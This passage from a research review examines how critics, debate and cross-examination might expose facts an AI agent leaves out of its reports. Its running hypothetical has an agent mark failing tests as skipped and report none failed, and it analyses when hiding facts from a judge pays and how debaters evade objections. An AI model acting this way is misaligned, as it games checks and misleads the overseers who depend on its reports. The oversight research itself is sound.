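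These checks raised macro-F1 from 0.559 to 0.730, but the share of answers with the right label fell from 77.6% to 75.3%. The model had been labelling too many answers ambivalent, which lowers macro-F1 because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Correcting this also led the model to wrongly upgrade 19 answers to clear replies. An overseer worried about evasion might prefer the version without the checks, which labels more answers ambivalent.

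Syed and Pedersen found that their model tended to accept an ambivalent answer that contained one concrete statement, even when the speaker went on to qualify it. It also tended to mark down direct answers in tentative language, such as "I believe we will consider raising funds". A detector with these errors would tend to mark down a careful agent for stating its uncertainty, and accept a firm statement from an agent about something slightly different from what it was asked.

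### Executives on earnings calls

*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses calls in which analysts question a company's executives about its results. It classifies answers as direct, intermediate (related to the question but missing its core) or fully evasive. For example, one executive declined to preview new products, which was fully evasive. Another, asked about possible acquisitions, talked about the company's strong finances, which was intermediate.

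The test set has 1,000 answers, split evenly among three classes. Two people labelled the same 100 answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.835, and 10 of their 11 disagreements involved the intermediate class. Gemini 3 Flash scored a macro-F1 of 84.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 84.4% and GPT-5.2 80.9%. Eva-4B, a small model that Ma and colleagues trained on 84,000 examples, scored 84.9%, up from 34.3% before training. Its similar score is unsurprising, because the larger models supplied its training labels and it mostly learned to reproduce them.

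Eva-4B scored 92.4% on fully evasive answers and 80.1% on intermediate ones. Just over half of its 152 errors were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, often because the executive had hedged. It therefore tended towards false alarms, unlike Kawada's system, which tended towards misses. But when an analyst asked for a number and the executive described specific actions instead, the model tended to accept the answer as direct. An agent could similarly answer "How many tests failed?" with a detailed account of what it fixed.

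Ma and colleagues also found that five or six of the top models misjudged the same third of the answers that Eva-4B got wrong. Those answers may be unclear cases that people would also disagree on, so more capable models might not score much higher.

### What the question does for the critic

A question reduces M, the set of material facts defined in the first section, to the one thing it asks for. The critic then only has to judge whether the reply supplies it, a kind of task Chen and colleagues found models good at. A critic looking for an omission also has to think of the question. This probably explains much of why models recognise evasions fairly well while Fox and colleagues' judges missed most deleted facts, although the scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

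This advantage often disappears when an answer is partial. A critic that sees the question "Which tests failed?" knows that the reply should name tests, but not how many. To recognise a partial answer, the critic often needs the full one, so it has to go back to the log. The very low score for partial answers fits this explanation, but they were also the rarest type, at 2.3% of the training examples, so the models had little chance to learn what the organisers counted as one.

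A clear answer can also conceal something. If the overseer asks "Do any tests fail?", the refund agent can truthfully reply "No, none fail", because it has marked the three failing tests as skipped. Every system in the contest should correctly classify that as an explicit reply. These systems check whether an answer fits the question, so they don't help when the overseer asks the wrong question.

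### Argument schemes and the questions they raise

A thin argument lacks a premise or evidence that nobody has asked for, but the argument's form often suggests what is missing. Douglas Walton and other argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of everyday reasoning, which they call argument schemes. Each scheme has typical premises, a conclusion and a set of critical questions to ask before accepting the conclusion.

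An appeal to expert opinion is one such scheme. It runs: this person is an expert in the subject, the person asserts something about it, so the assertion is probably true. Suppose the refund agent writes, "The maintainer of the currency library says its rounding is reliable, so this change is safe to release." The scheme's critical questions, adapted to this case, include:

- Is the maintainer an expert on the shop's refund code, or only on the library?
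- What exactly did the maintainer say, and about which version?
- Might the maintainer be biased?
- Do other experts agree?
- Is the claim consistent with the other evidence, such as the test results?

The last question leads the overseer to the three skipped tests, although they appear in neither the agent's argument nor the scheme. A set of critical questions therefore works like a domain checklist, except that the overseer chooses it by the form of the argument instead of the type of job. The questions only help when the agent makes an argument. The original refund report only stated that 48 tests passed and none failed, so it contained no argument to question.

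### Can models ask those questions?

*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) compared questions based on argument schemes with questions written by models. It used 21 passages from US election debates and *Moral Maze*, a BBC discussion programme, in which other researchers had labelled the schemes. Filling in the schemes' templates by hand produced 129 questions. Llama-2 and Zephyr, two small models of the time, produced 495, but only 137 (28%) were relevant to the passage and could weaken one of its labelled arguments if answered.

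Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama-2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr. Zephyr began to produce questions that could be asked of any text, such as what assumptions the argument makes.

The two methods tended to produce questions about different things. The counts for the models include only valid questions, and a question that applies to several arguments is counted once for each.

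| What the question probes | From schemes (129) | From models (207) |
|---|---|---|
| Link between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Evidence for a claim | 24% | 27% |
| Possible exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Reliability of a source | 11% | 3% |
| Definition of a term | 0% | 16% |

Calvo Figueras and Agerri emphasise that the schemes' questions are mostly about links, while the models' questions are mostly about evidence. Those differences are modest. The gap is much wider for questions about exceptions, which the models rarely asked, and it matters more for omissions. An exception is some other fact in the particular case that defeats the argument, and a fact an agent omitted may well be one. Only a quarter of the models' valid questions had a counterpart among the schemes' questions, so an overseer could gain by using both.

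*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), a larger follow-up, collected 220 passages and nearly 5,000 questions. Annotators who worked as journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question useful, unhelpful or invalid, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.54. In the test, 11 models each wrote three questions for each of 34 passages. The researchers gave each new question the label of the annotated question it matched and counted unmatched questions as failures. A model's score was the percentage of its questions labelled useful.

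Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 56.65, followed by o4-mini at 54.14 and GPT-4o at 53.70. These figures slightly understate the models' performance because some useful questions had no match. All of the models are now old. Many of the questions were formulaic. Half of the Qwen models' questions followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. Claude relied on a similar template but was better at choosing which claim to put in it.

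Models were also poor judges of each other's questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had three models label questions without the human-labelled examples, and none agreed with people at a kappa above 0.1. When a question was based on a misreading of the passage, the judge they examined most closely often adopted the misreading. An overseer therefore couldn't have relied on these models to pick the best questions from a long list.

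Giving a model the scheme seems to help. In a contest on the same data, Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) report a best score of 67.6 in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, and three of the four top teams used the scheme labels. The winning system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), gave a model the definition and question templates of each scheme in the passage, then had a model acting as a strict judge choose the best three questions. The two highest-ranking teams also used commercial models when most others used open-weight ones, so the schemes may not fully explain the results. An agent's report also wouldn't come with its schemes labelled.

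Another approach is to teach a model to write out an argument's unstated steps. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, found that models trained to do this outperformed models without the training across seven critical-thinking tasks. This should help with thin arguments, since a missing premise is easier to challenge once it is stated.

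### A rule that may exclude questions about omissions

Under the prompt in the 2025 benchmark, a question isn't useful if it "introduces new concepts not mentioned in the text", and the annotators labelled such questions invalid. The rule has a sensible purpose, because a model can bring in its own biases through a new topic, and a tenth of the model questions in the 2024 study introduced new topics. But a question about an omitted fact may need a concept that the text lacks.

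"Did you skip any tests?" would probably be an invalid question about the refund report, because the report never mentions skipping. "What have you left out?" introduces no new concepts, but the guidelines also reject questions that could apply to any text. A question built from the report's own terms, such as "How many tests does the suite contain, and what happened to each one?", would be excellent, but it takes more skill to write than the other two.

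A high score on this benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model can challenge what a text argues, but weaker evidence that it would ask about what the text omits. Annotators could test how much the rule against new concepts matters by checking how many of the questions rejected under it would have exposed a real omission.

### Reviewing papers and proofs

Reviewers of research papers are supposed to notice when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a reviewing agent built around this task. The agent reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. It gives each claim a status, such as "to be verified", "supported" or "weak", and revises it as it reads. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, and training penalises the agent for finishing before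 it has read all the main sections.

The design is suited to spotting thin arguments. In one illustration, a paper's introduction claims "robustness across domains". The agent logs the claim, later finds that the experiments cover only one domain, and records the lack of evidence.

However, the test with known answers measured whether systems noticed errors. Fang and colleagues used 115 papers, each with one logical error that other researchers had planted in a finding, result or conclusion. ProReviewer, which has 8 billion parameters, mentioned the error in 27% of cases. The best baseline, a system called AI-Scientist-v2 running on a model with 397 billion parameters, mentioned it in 21%, and the other baselines scored between 2% and 19%. ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 is about seven papers and could be chance. The comparison measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether ProReviewer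 also raised more false objections.

These rates are far below those for false statements in clinical notes, where the judges had only a short transcript to check. A reviewer looking for a planted error in a paper may have to connect a sentence in the conclusion with a number in a table many pages earlier. A critic checking an agent's report against a long log would have the same difficulty finding false statements, and would also have to look for omissions.

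In some of its misses, ProReviewer found the planted error and wrote it in its log, but left it out of the review. Two human auditors found that the log supported 98.3% of the points in a sample of its reviews, but they checked only points that appeared in the reviews, so they couldn't detect any that the agent had left out. An overseer who uses an AI critic should probably keep the critic's notes as well as its verdict.

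Proofs allow a stricter check, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before. It therefore rejects proofs with missing steps as well as those with false ones. Most of what agents report can't be checked this way, because a claim like "this change is safe to release" has no agreed formal statement. The proofs in Smyth and colleagues' overclaiming study contained planted faults, so that part of their study also measured how well agents find errors.

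### Judging research proposals

A proposal for an experiment has no results to check, so a judge has to assess its reasoning. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety experiments. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

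With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 69%, so even that modest result could be luck.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made a serious attempt. By the commenter's rough calculation, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise the models' scores, but it might also change the researchers' preferences.

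TASTE measures preferences, which depend on much more than gaps or errors. A researcher may reject a proposal with a complete argument because its question is dull, or prefer one with a gap because the idea is promising. A test of thin arguments could instead use pairs of proposals that are identical except that one leaves out a premise its conclusion needs.

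## Will an opponent in a debate expose what was left out?

In a debate, two models argue before a judge, and each gains by exposing the other's faults. This gives the opponent a reason to search for what was left out, whereas a checklist only finds gaps that someone thought to list, and critical questions can only be asked about an argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate so that people could supervise them on questions too hard to judge directly.

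In the debate game, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent looks for the fact that most weakens the other's last claim, rather than listing everything relevant about both places, so the judge only has to follow one line of argument.

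Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Something similar should hold for omissions. To prove its report complete, an agent has to account for every material fact it had, but an opponent can prove the report incomplete with a single omitted fact. Chen and colleagues argued that an incomplete answer key doesn't supply this kind of witness by itself.

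### A selective quotation

Suppose the refund agent argues that the shop can release its change to customers abroad. The judge can't read the manual for the currency library, but both debaters can quote from it, and a program checks that each quotation is genuine. The manual reads: "Rounding is exact for currencies with two decimal places. Amounts in yen must go through a separate function." The agent quotes only the first sentence, which passes the check. The opponent then quotes the second sentence, along with a line of the agent's code that sends every currency through the same function. The judge now knows about the problem without having read the manual or suspected that the agent left something out.

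For this to work, the opponent has to know about the second sentence and be able to show it to the judge within the length limit, in a form that nobody can fake. The judge then has to give it enough weight. If each of these three conditions is met 80% of the time when the previous ones have been, the opponent exposes the gap only about 51% of the time (0.8³).

Whether that is enough to discourage hiding depends on what happens to an agent that gets caught. Let a be the chance of approval if the agent discloses the fact, b the chance if it hides the fact successfully, and c the chance if the opponent exposes it. If the opponent exposes hidden facts with probability e, hiding stops paying when

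$$(1-e)\,b + e\,c < a, \quad \text{or} \quad e > \frac{b-a}{b-c}$$

Suppose an agent scores a = 0.5 for disclosing a fact, b = 0.9 for hiding it successfully and c = 0.1 for being exposed. The opponent then has to expose hidden facts more than half the time to make disclosure the better choice. But if the judge treats an exposed agent like one that disclosed the fact, c equals a, and hiding is better unless the opponent always succeeds. Exposure therefore has to leave the agent worse off than disclosure would, and Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent reveals.

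### Pixels as evidence

Irving and colleagues tried a version of the game without language. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and made different claims about which digit it was. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. They couldn't fake a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

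Many of the successful lies passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. Irving and colleagues suspect that this rule helped those lies succeed, since an honest program could otherwise have disproved an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have a white stroke. The same difficulty arises with agents, because the evidence of a gap is often that something is missing, such as a test run after the last edit. An opponent needs a way to show that it is missing, which a single quotation can't always do.

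The experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it didn't show whether the opponent helped or whether any well-chosen pixels would have worked as well. A later version added consultancy, in which a single agent makes its case to the judge with no opponent. The judge saw four of an image's 36 patches. When the judge had trained only on random patches, the single agent's answers became less accurate as it optimised harder against the judge, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. When the judge had trained on patches that agents chose to show it, no form of debate did meaningfully better than consultancy. In this small setting, an opponent protected the judge from selective evidence mainly when the judge had not learned to expect it.

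### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiment to show a benefit from debate on realistic questions used people as debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team. The judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters had read. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

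In the consultancy condition, a single expert argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong in half the cases, and had twice as much space per turn as a debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were about a third shorter, and debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants. Data collection wasn't fully controlled, because the team introduced consultancy partway through and the mix of participants changed.

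Michael and colleagues then tagged every wrong verdict with its likely causes, often more than one. The table shows the causes most relevant to omission.

| What went wrong | Consultancy errors | Debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side didn't present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
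| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side didn't respond to its opponent | 0% | 21% |

These percentages can mislead, because judges erred less often in debates. The accuracy figures imply about 25 errors in each condition, so important evidence failed to reach the judge in about 18 of the 96 consultancies (13 with a dishonest consultant and five with an honest one) and about 11 of the 154 debates. The drop from 19% of sessions to 7% is a large improvement, though the small counts make it imprecise.

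Debate relies on the opponent, rather than the judge, to find what was left out, but opponents overlook things too. These debaters were trained, could read the whole story and had an incentive to win, yet evidence they failed to use contributed to almost half of the errors. The remaining rows involve the other conditions. Some judges ended the debate before anyone could reply, and others saw the decisive argument but gave it too little weight.

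Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters will miss less, and expect consultancy to get worse, because dishonest consultants will hide more. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve as well. Debate's value for oversight therefore depends on whether debaters get better at exposing omissions faster than they get better at hiding them, which a comparison between students and one AI model can't show.

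Debate did not help judges when the AI model, GPT-4, did the arguing. They were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants, so an opponent had less deception to expose.

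A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI debaters on the same kind of question (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). They used GPT-4 Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
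| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% |

Without help, people in the second experiment chose the right answer 60% of the time and models 48%. When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, the AI judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. That supports the prediction about skill, at least for models already trained to be honest.

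In debates, the most common cause of errors was a weak case from the honest side, usually because it chose poor quotations. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge failed to elicit key quotations from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. An opponent challenging an agent's report would similarly need a log that neither side could alter.

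### When the judge can see the evidence

In these experiments, an opponent could help just by showing the judge text it would not otherwise have seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much of this benefit remains when the judge already has all the information the debaters have. In three of their nine sets of questions, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and images, the judge and the debaters had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

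Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a more demanding comparison. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, did not significantly help Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse.

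Giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it, so an overseer who can read the agent's log should do so rather than rely on two models to describe it. But reading the log may not be enough, since the judges in Fox and colleagues' study had the full transcript of each consultation and still missed most of the deleted facts. Omissions in an agent's report can fall between the two kinds of task that Kenton and colleagues compared, because the overseer can look up the evidence but has no reason to. An opponent that cites the right line of the log would save the overseer the search, but nobody has measured how much that helps.

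Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how agents behave. The consultant was then right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges usually believed it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice.

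### Newer models, mixed results

More recent work has dropped the assigned sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem and a critic decided whether to agree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how macro-F1 changed compared with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed.

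| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while their rate of rejecting correct ones stayed roughly flat. Allowing the critic to agree matters for omissions, because a critic that had to attack every report would have a reason to present trivial gaps as serious ones and would have to invent faults in complete reports.

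Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no benefit, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and took its objection on trust. With only five pairings, other explanations are possible. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a rewritten account by the same researchers, adds a mathematics task and emphasises that the judge itself has to be capable enough.

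Claims of omission may be relatively easy to check. If a critic cites the log line recording three skipped tests, a judge can look up the line and then search the report for any mention of the tests. Deciding whether the omitted fact is material takes more judgement.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique did nearly as well as a full debate and cost less. This weakens the case for debate as a remedy for omissions, because it suggests the opponent is much like the critics in earlier sections, which often failed to notice what was missing. Telling a model that it wins by finding a gap gives it a reason to look, but may not make it able to find one. Training might, but these experiments didn't train the models to debate.

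### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer who expects a report to be sound may also discount an opponent's evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges with prior beliefs, about half of which were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges included 507 people across five experimental conditions.

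In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The paper's title overstates the human result. The percentages imply that only 92 people were in the debate condition, and a 95% interval around their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, which accounts for part of the contrast with consultancy. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

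The effect of debate on AI judges' accuracy varied by model. When the judges were given no belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave models a true or false belief in their instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy rose by about ten points after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly held to what it had been told, and when that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after it read the debate. This resembles Brown and colleagues' finding that judges often defer to a false note from an expert, even after finding evidence against it.

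This experiment is a harsh test of debate, because the debaters had no source text to quote. They could assert a fact the other side had left out, but they couldn't prove it. An opponent who can quote an agent's log would be in a stronger position, particularly if the judge can check the quotation.

### Attacking a list with something missing

Debate theory has its own difficulty with omissions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed rules for debating claims too large for a judge to check directly. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, Bob, picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

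Suppose a claim is true if most published papers in a field support it, and Alice asserts that two thirds do. If the claim is in fact false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all her entries must be lies. Bob picks at random from the two thirds she listed as supportive, and his chance of finding a lie is at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Bob can repeat the debate until he is almost certain to catch Alice. If Alice instead asserts that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on small errors. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

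However, Bob can pick only from the claims Alice has stated. If she leaves the unfavourable papers off her list, every remaining entry may be true. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that a person can check whether the smaller claims together settle the larger one. For the refund agent, the smaller claims might be that pounds round correctly and that 48 tests pass. Bob could investigate both and find them true. Someone would still have to notice that the two claims don't show that the change is safe, which is the original problem of spotting an omission.

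The rules do allow the judge to reject a breakdown that is hard to verify. An overseer could use this to insist on lists whose completeness is easy to check, such as a list with one entry for each of the 51 tests. The agent would then have to either disclose that three tests were skipped or make a false statement about them that Bob can find.

None of these experiments planted omissions. In the story experiments, gaps arose because one side had to defend a wrong answer and had good reason not to quote the passages against it. One of the two answers was always wrong, so an honest opponent had something to find every time. There was no equivalent of a clean twin, so we can't tell how often an opponent would persuade a judge that a complete report was missing something important.

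A good first test would use Fox and colleagues' paired clinical notes. An opponent could read the transcript and challenge each version of the note before a judge. Researchers could then record how often the opponent raised the deleted fact, how often the judge accepted the point, and how often the opponent and judge rejected the unaltered note. Comparing the opponent with a single critic given the same transcript would show whether an incentive to win helps a model notice omissions.

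## Can follow-up questions draw out what an agent withheld?

The overseer in the refund example could ask the agent whether any tests failed after its change. The agent would then have to admit the failures, evade the question or lie. A critic can recognise many evasions and can check a lie against the log, so the right question can turn an omission into a fault that is easier to catch, but somebody has to think of that question.

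### Questioning an earlier copy

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one, in front of a judge who lacked their expertise. Dishonest debaters often escaped awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, complaining that they were badly specified, or replying with new questions. The debates were unreliable even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

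The team then had debaters split their answers into smaller claims, so that an opponent could attack one at a time. Dishonest debaters could get around this by being ambiguous. Suppose a debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each claim is true only if "between" includes the number 5, and in that case 5 is counted twice.

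| Where 5 belongs | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ranges | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| First range only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second claim is false |
| Second range only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first claim is false |

The argument fails whichever meaning the debater chooses. But a debater who can choose after hearing the objection can answer any objection, by saying that 5 belongs to the range in whichever claim the opponent disputes.

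The team's solution was cross-examination, which means questioning a debater so that its answers commit it to a position or expose an inconsistency. With AI debaters, it would work like this:

1. The system saves a copy of the dishonest debater as it was when it made the argument.
2. The opponent asks the copy exactly what "between 5 and 10" means.
3. The copy answers, for example, "greater than 5 and at most 10". It can't choose a meaning to suit the objection, because it doesn't know what the objection will be.
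4. The opponent attacks the claim that this meaning makes false. Here that is the second claim, since 7 is the only prime in the range.
5. If the debater now tries to use another meaning, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer.

People can't be copied, so the team instead let the debaters return to the earlier round when an answer surprised the opponent, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. This relied on some good faith from the debaters.

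A dishonest AI debater might try to avoid commitment by answering unpredictably. The opponent could then question several copies that can't communicate with each other. If each copy gives one of two incompatible answers, and gives the first with probability q, the chance that n copies contradict each other is

$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

With q = 0.8, this probability is 67% for five copies and 89% for ten. With q = 1, it is zero for any number of copies. Cross-examination is therefore better at exposing inconsistency than consistent silence. If every copy of the refund agent leaves out the three skipped tests, their reports will agree.

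The team hoped that cross-examination would also deal with evasive debaters. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. This doesn't help much with omissions, since an agent that hides a failed test doesn't need to rely on any claim about it.

The method also depends on how much the questioner knows. The team proved that, in an idealised setting, cross-examination lets debate settle a much larger class of problems, including some whose full solutions are too long for a judge to read. The proof assumes that the honest debater knows everything the dishonest one knows. An overseer questioning an agent usually knows less than the agent, and may not know there is anything to ask about.

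Earlier copies could still help with omissions. Suppose the refund agent skipped the tests at step 40 and wrote its report at step 300. An overseer could ask a copy saved at step 41 what problems it had run into. That copy would still have the failures in its context and wouldn't have a finished report to defend, so it might give a fuller answer than the final agent. The OpenAI team didn't test this, because its debaters were people arguing about physics.

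### Questions built from what a model has said

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated cross-examination to catch factual errors. One model, the examinee, made a claim such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". Another model, the examiner, asked questions about the claim and could ask follow-ups for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim was correct. In this example, the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, and the examinee contradicted its claim by naming Hymenaeus.

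The researchers tested this on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, using models that are now very old. When ChatGPT examined its own answers through indirect questions and the researchers took a majority vote over three examinations, it caught between 76% and 84% of its false claims, depending on the question set. Challenging ChatGPT directly by asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18% to 36%.

The examiner chose its questions without a fixed procedure. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found that the examiner rephrased the original claim as a question in about 60% of them. Its other common approaches were asking about things that would have to be true if the claim were true, splitting the claim into steps, and asking for supporting evidence.

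Follow-up rounds probably helped less than the paper suggests. It reports that removing them lowered GPT-3's F1 by about ten points on one question set, but the baseline for that figure was a majority vote over three examinations. Compared with a single examination, the drop was between 0.2 and 3.9 points across the four question sets.

Cross-examination failed mainly when the examinee's false answers supported each other. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered a question falsely. An agent whose notes no longer mentioned the skipped tests could give similarly consistent answers by honestly describing a suite of 48 tests.

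*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more structured method to question a model's explanation of its answer. The system breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It looks for combinations of statements that could reveal a contradiction, then has a language model turn the best ones into yes-or-no questions. Each question comes with the answer the model being questioned should give if it is consistent.

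For example, a model had to decide which of two guests at a charity dinner was "giving", the one donating items for auction or the one handing out flyers. It wrote that the first guest was giving items, but then chose the second. The system then asked whether donating items implied that the first guest was giving them. A consistent model would answer yes, which contradicts the earlier choice of the second guest.

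Villa and colleagues present follow-up questions as a way to find omissions and inaccuracies in explanations, but they evaluated only the quality of the questions, not how many omissions or contradictions the answers revealed. Human evaluators gave the top rating to 45.0% of the questions requested from the best version of the system, compared with 38.3% for the best language model working alone. These figures come from only 20 explanations, or about 18 of 40 questions and 23 of 60, so the difference could easily be chance.

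Both methods start from the model's claims, so they mostly test whether those claims are consistent with each other, and the refund agent's are. Since the report mentions 48 passes, an examiner might ask how many tests the suite contains, but neither method makes that question likely.

The lowest-priority pattern in *Cross-Examiner* could be adapted to look for omissions. It builds a question from the original question text alone, including facts that the explanation never mentioned. If the agent's log replaced that text, the system could in principle ask about logged events missing from the report. It would then need a way to pick out the few events that matter from hundreds of steps.

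### Do questions help judges?

Khan and colleagues ran one version of their debates in which a human judge could comment after each round, ask either side for clarification and direct attention to a particular point. In another version, the judge only read the finished transcript. Judges' accuracy was identical in both. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

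The debaters may already have been arguing about the most important points, leaving little for the judge to add. The judges also hadn't read the story, so they couldn't know which passages to ask for. The result is weak evidence about questioning a lone agent, because each debater always had an opponent to challenge them. In the study's consultancies, which had a single expert, either the human judge or GPT-4 Turbo always asked questions. The study had no consultancies without questions, so we can't tell how much the questions helped.

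Results from other consultancy experiments suggest that questions are not enough. Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions included questions to the consultant but didn't make people more accurate. Michael and colleagues' judges could ask anything, but they often couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

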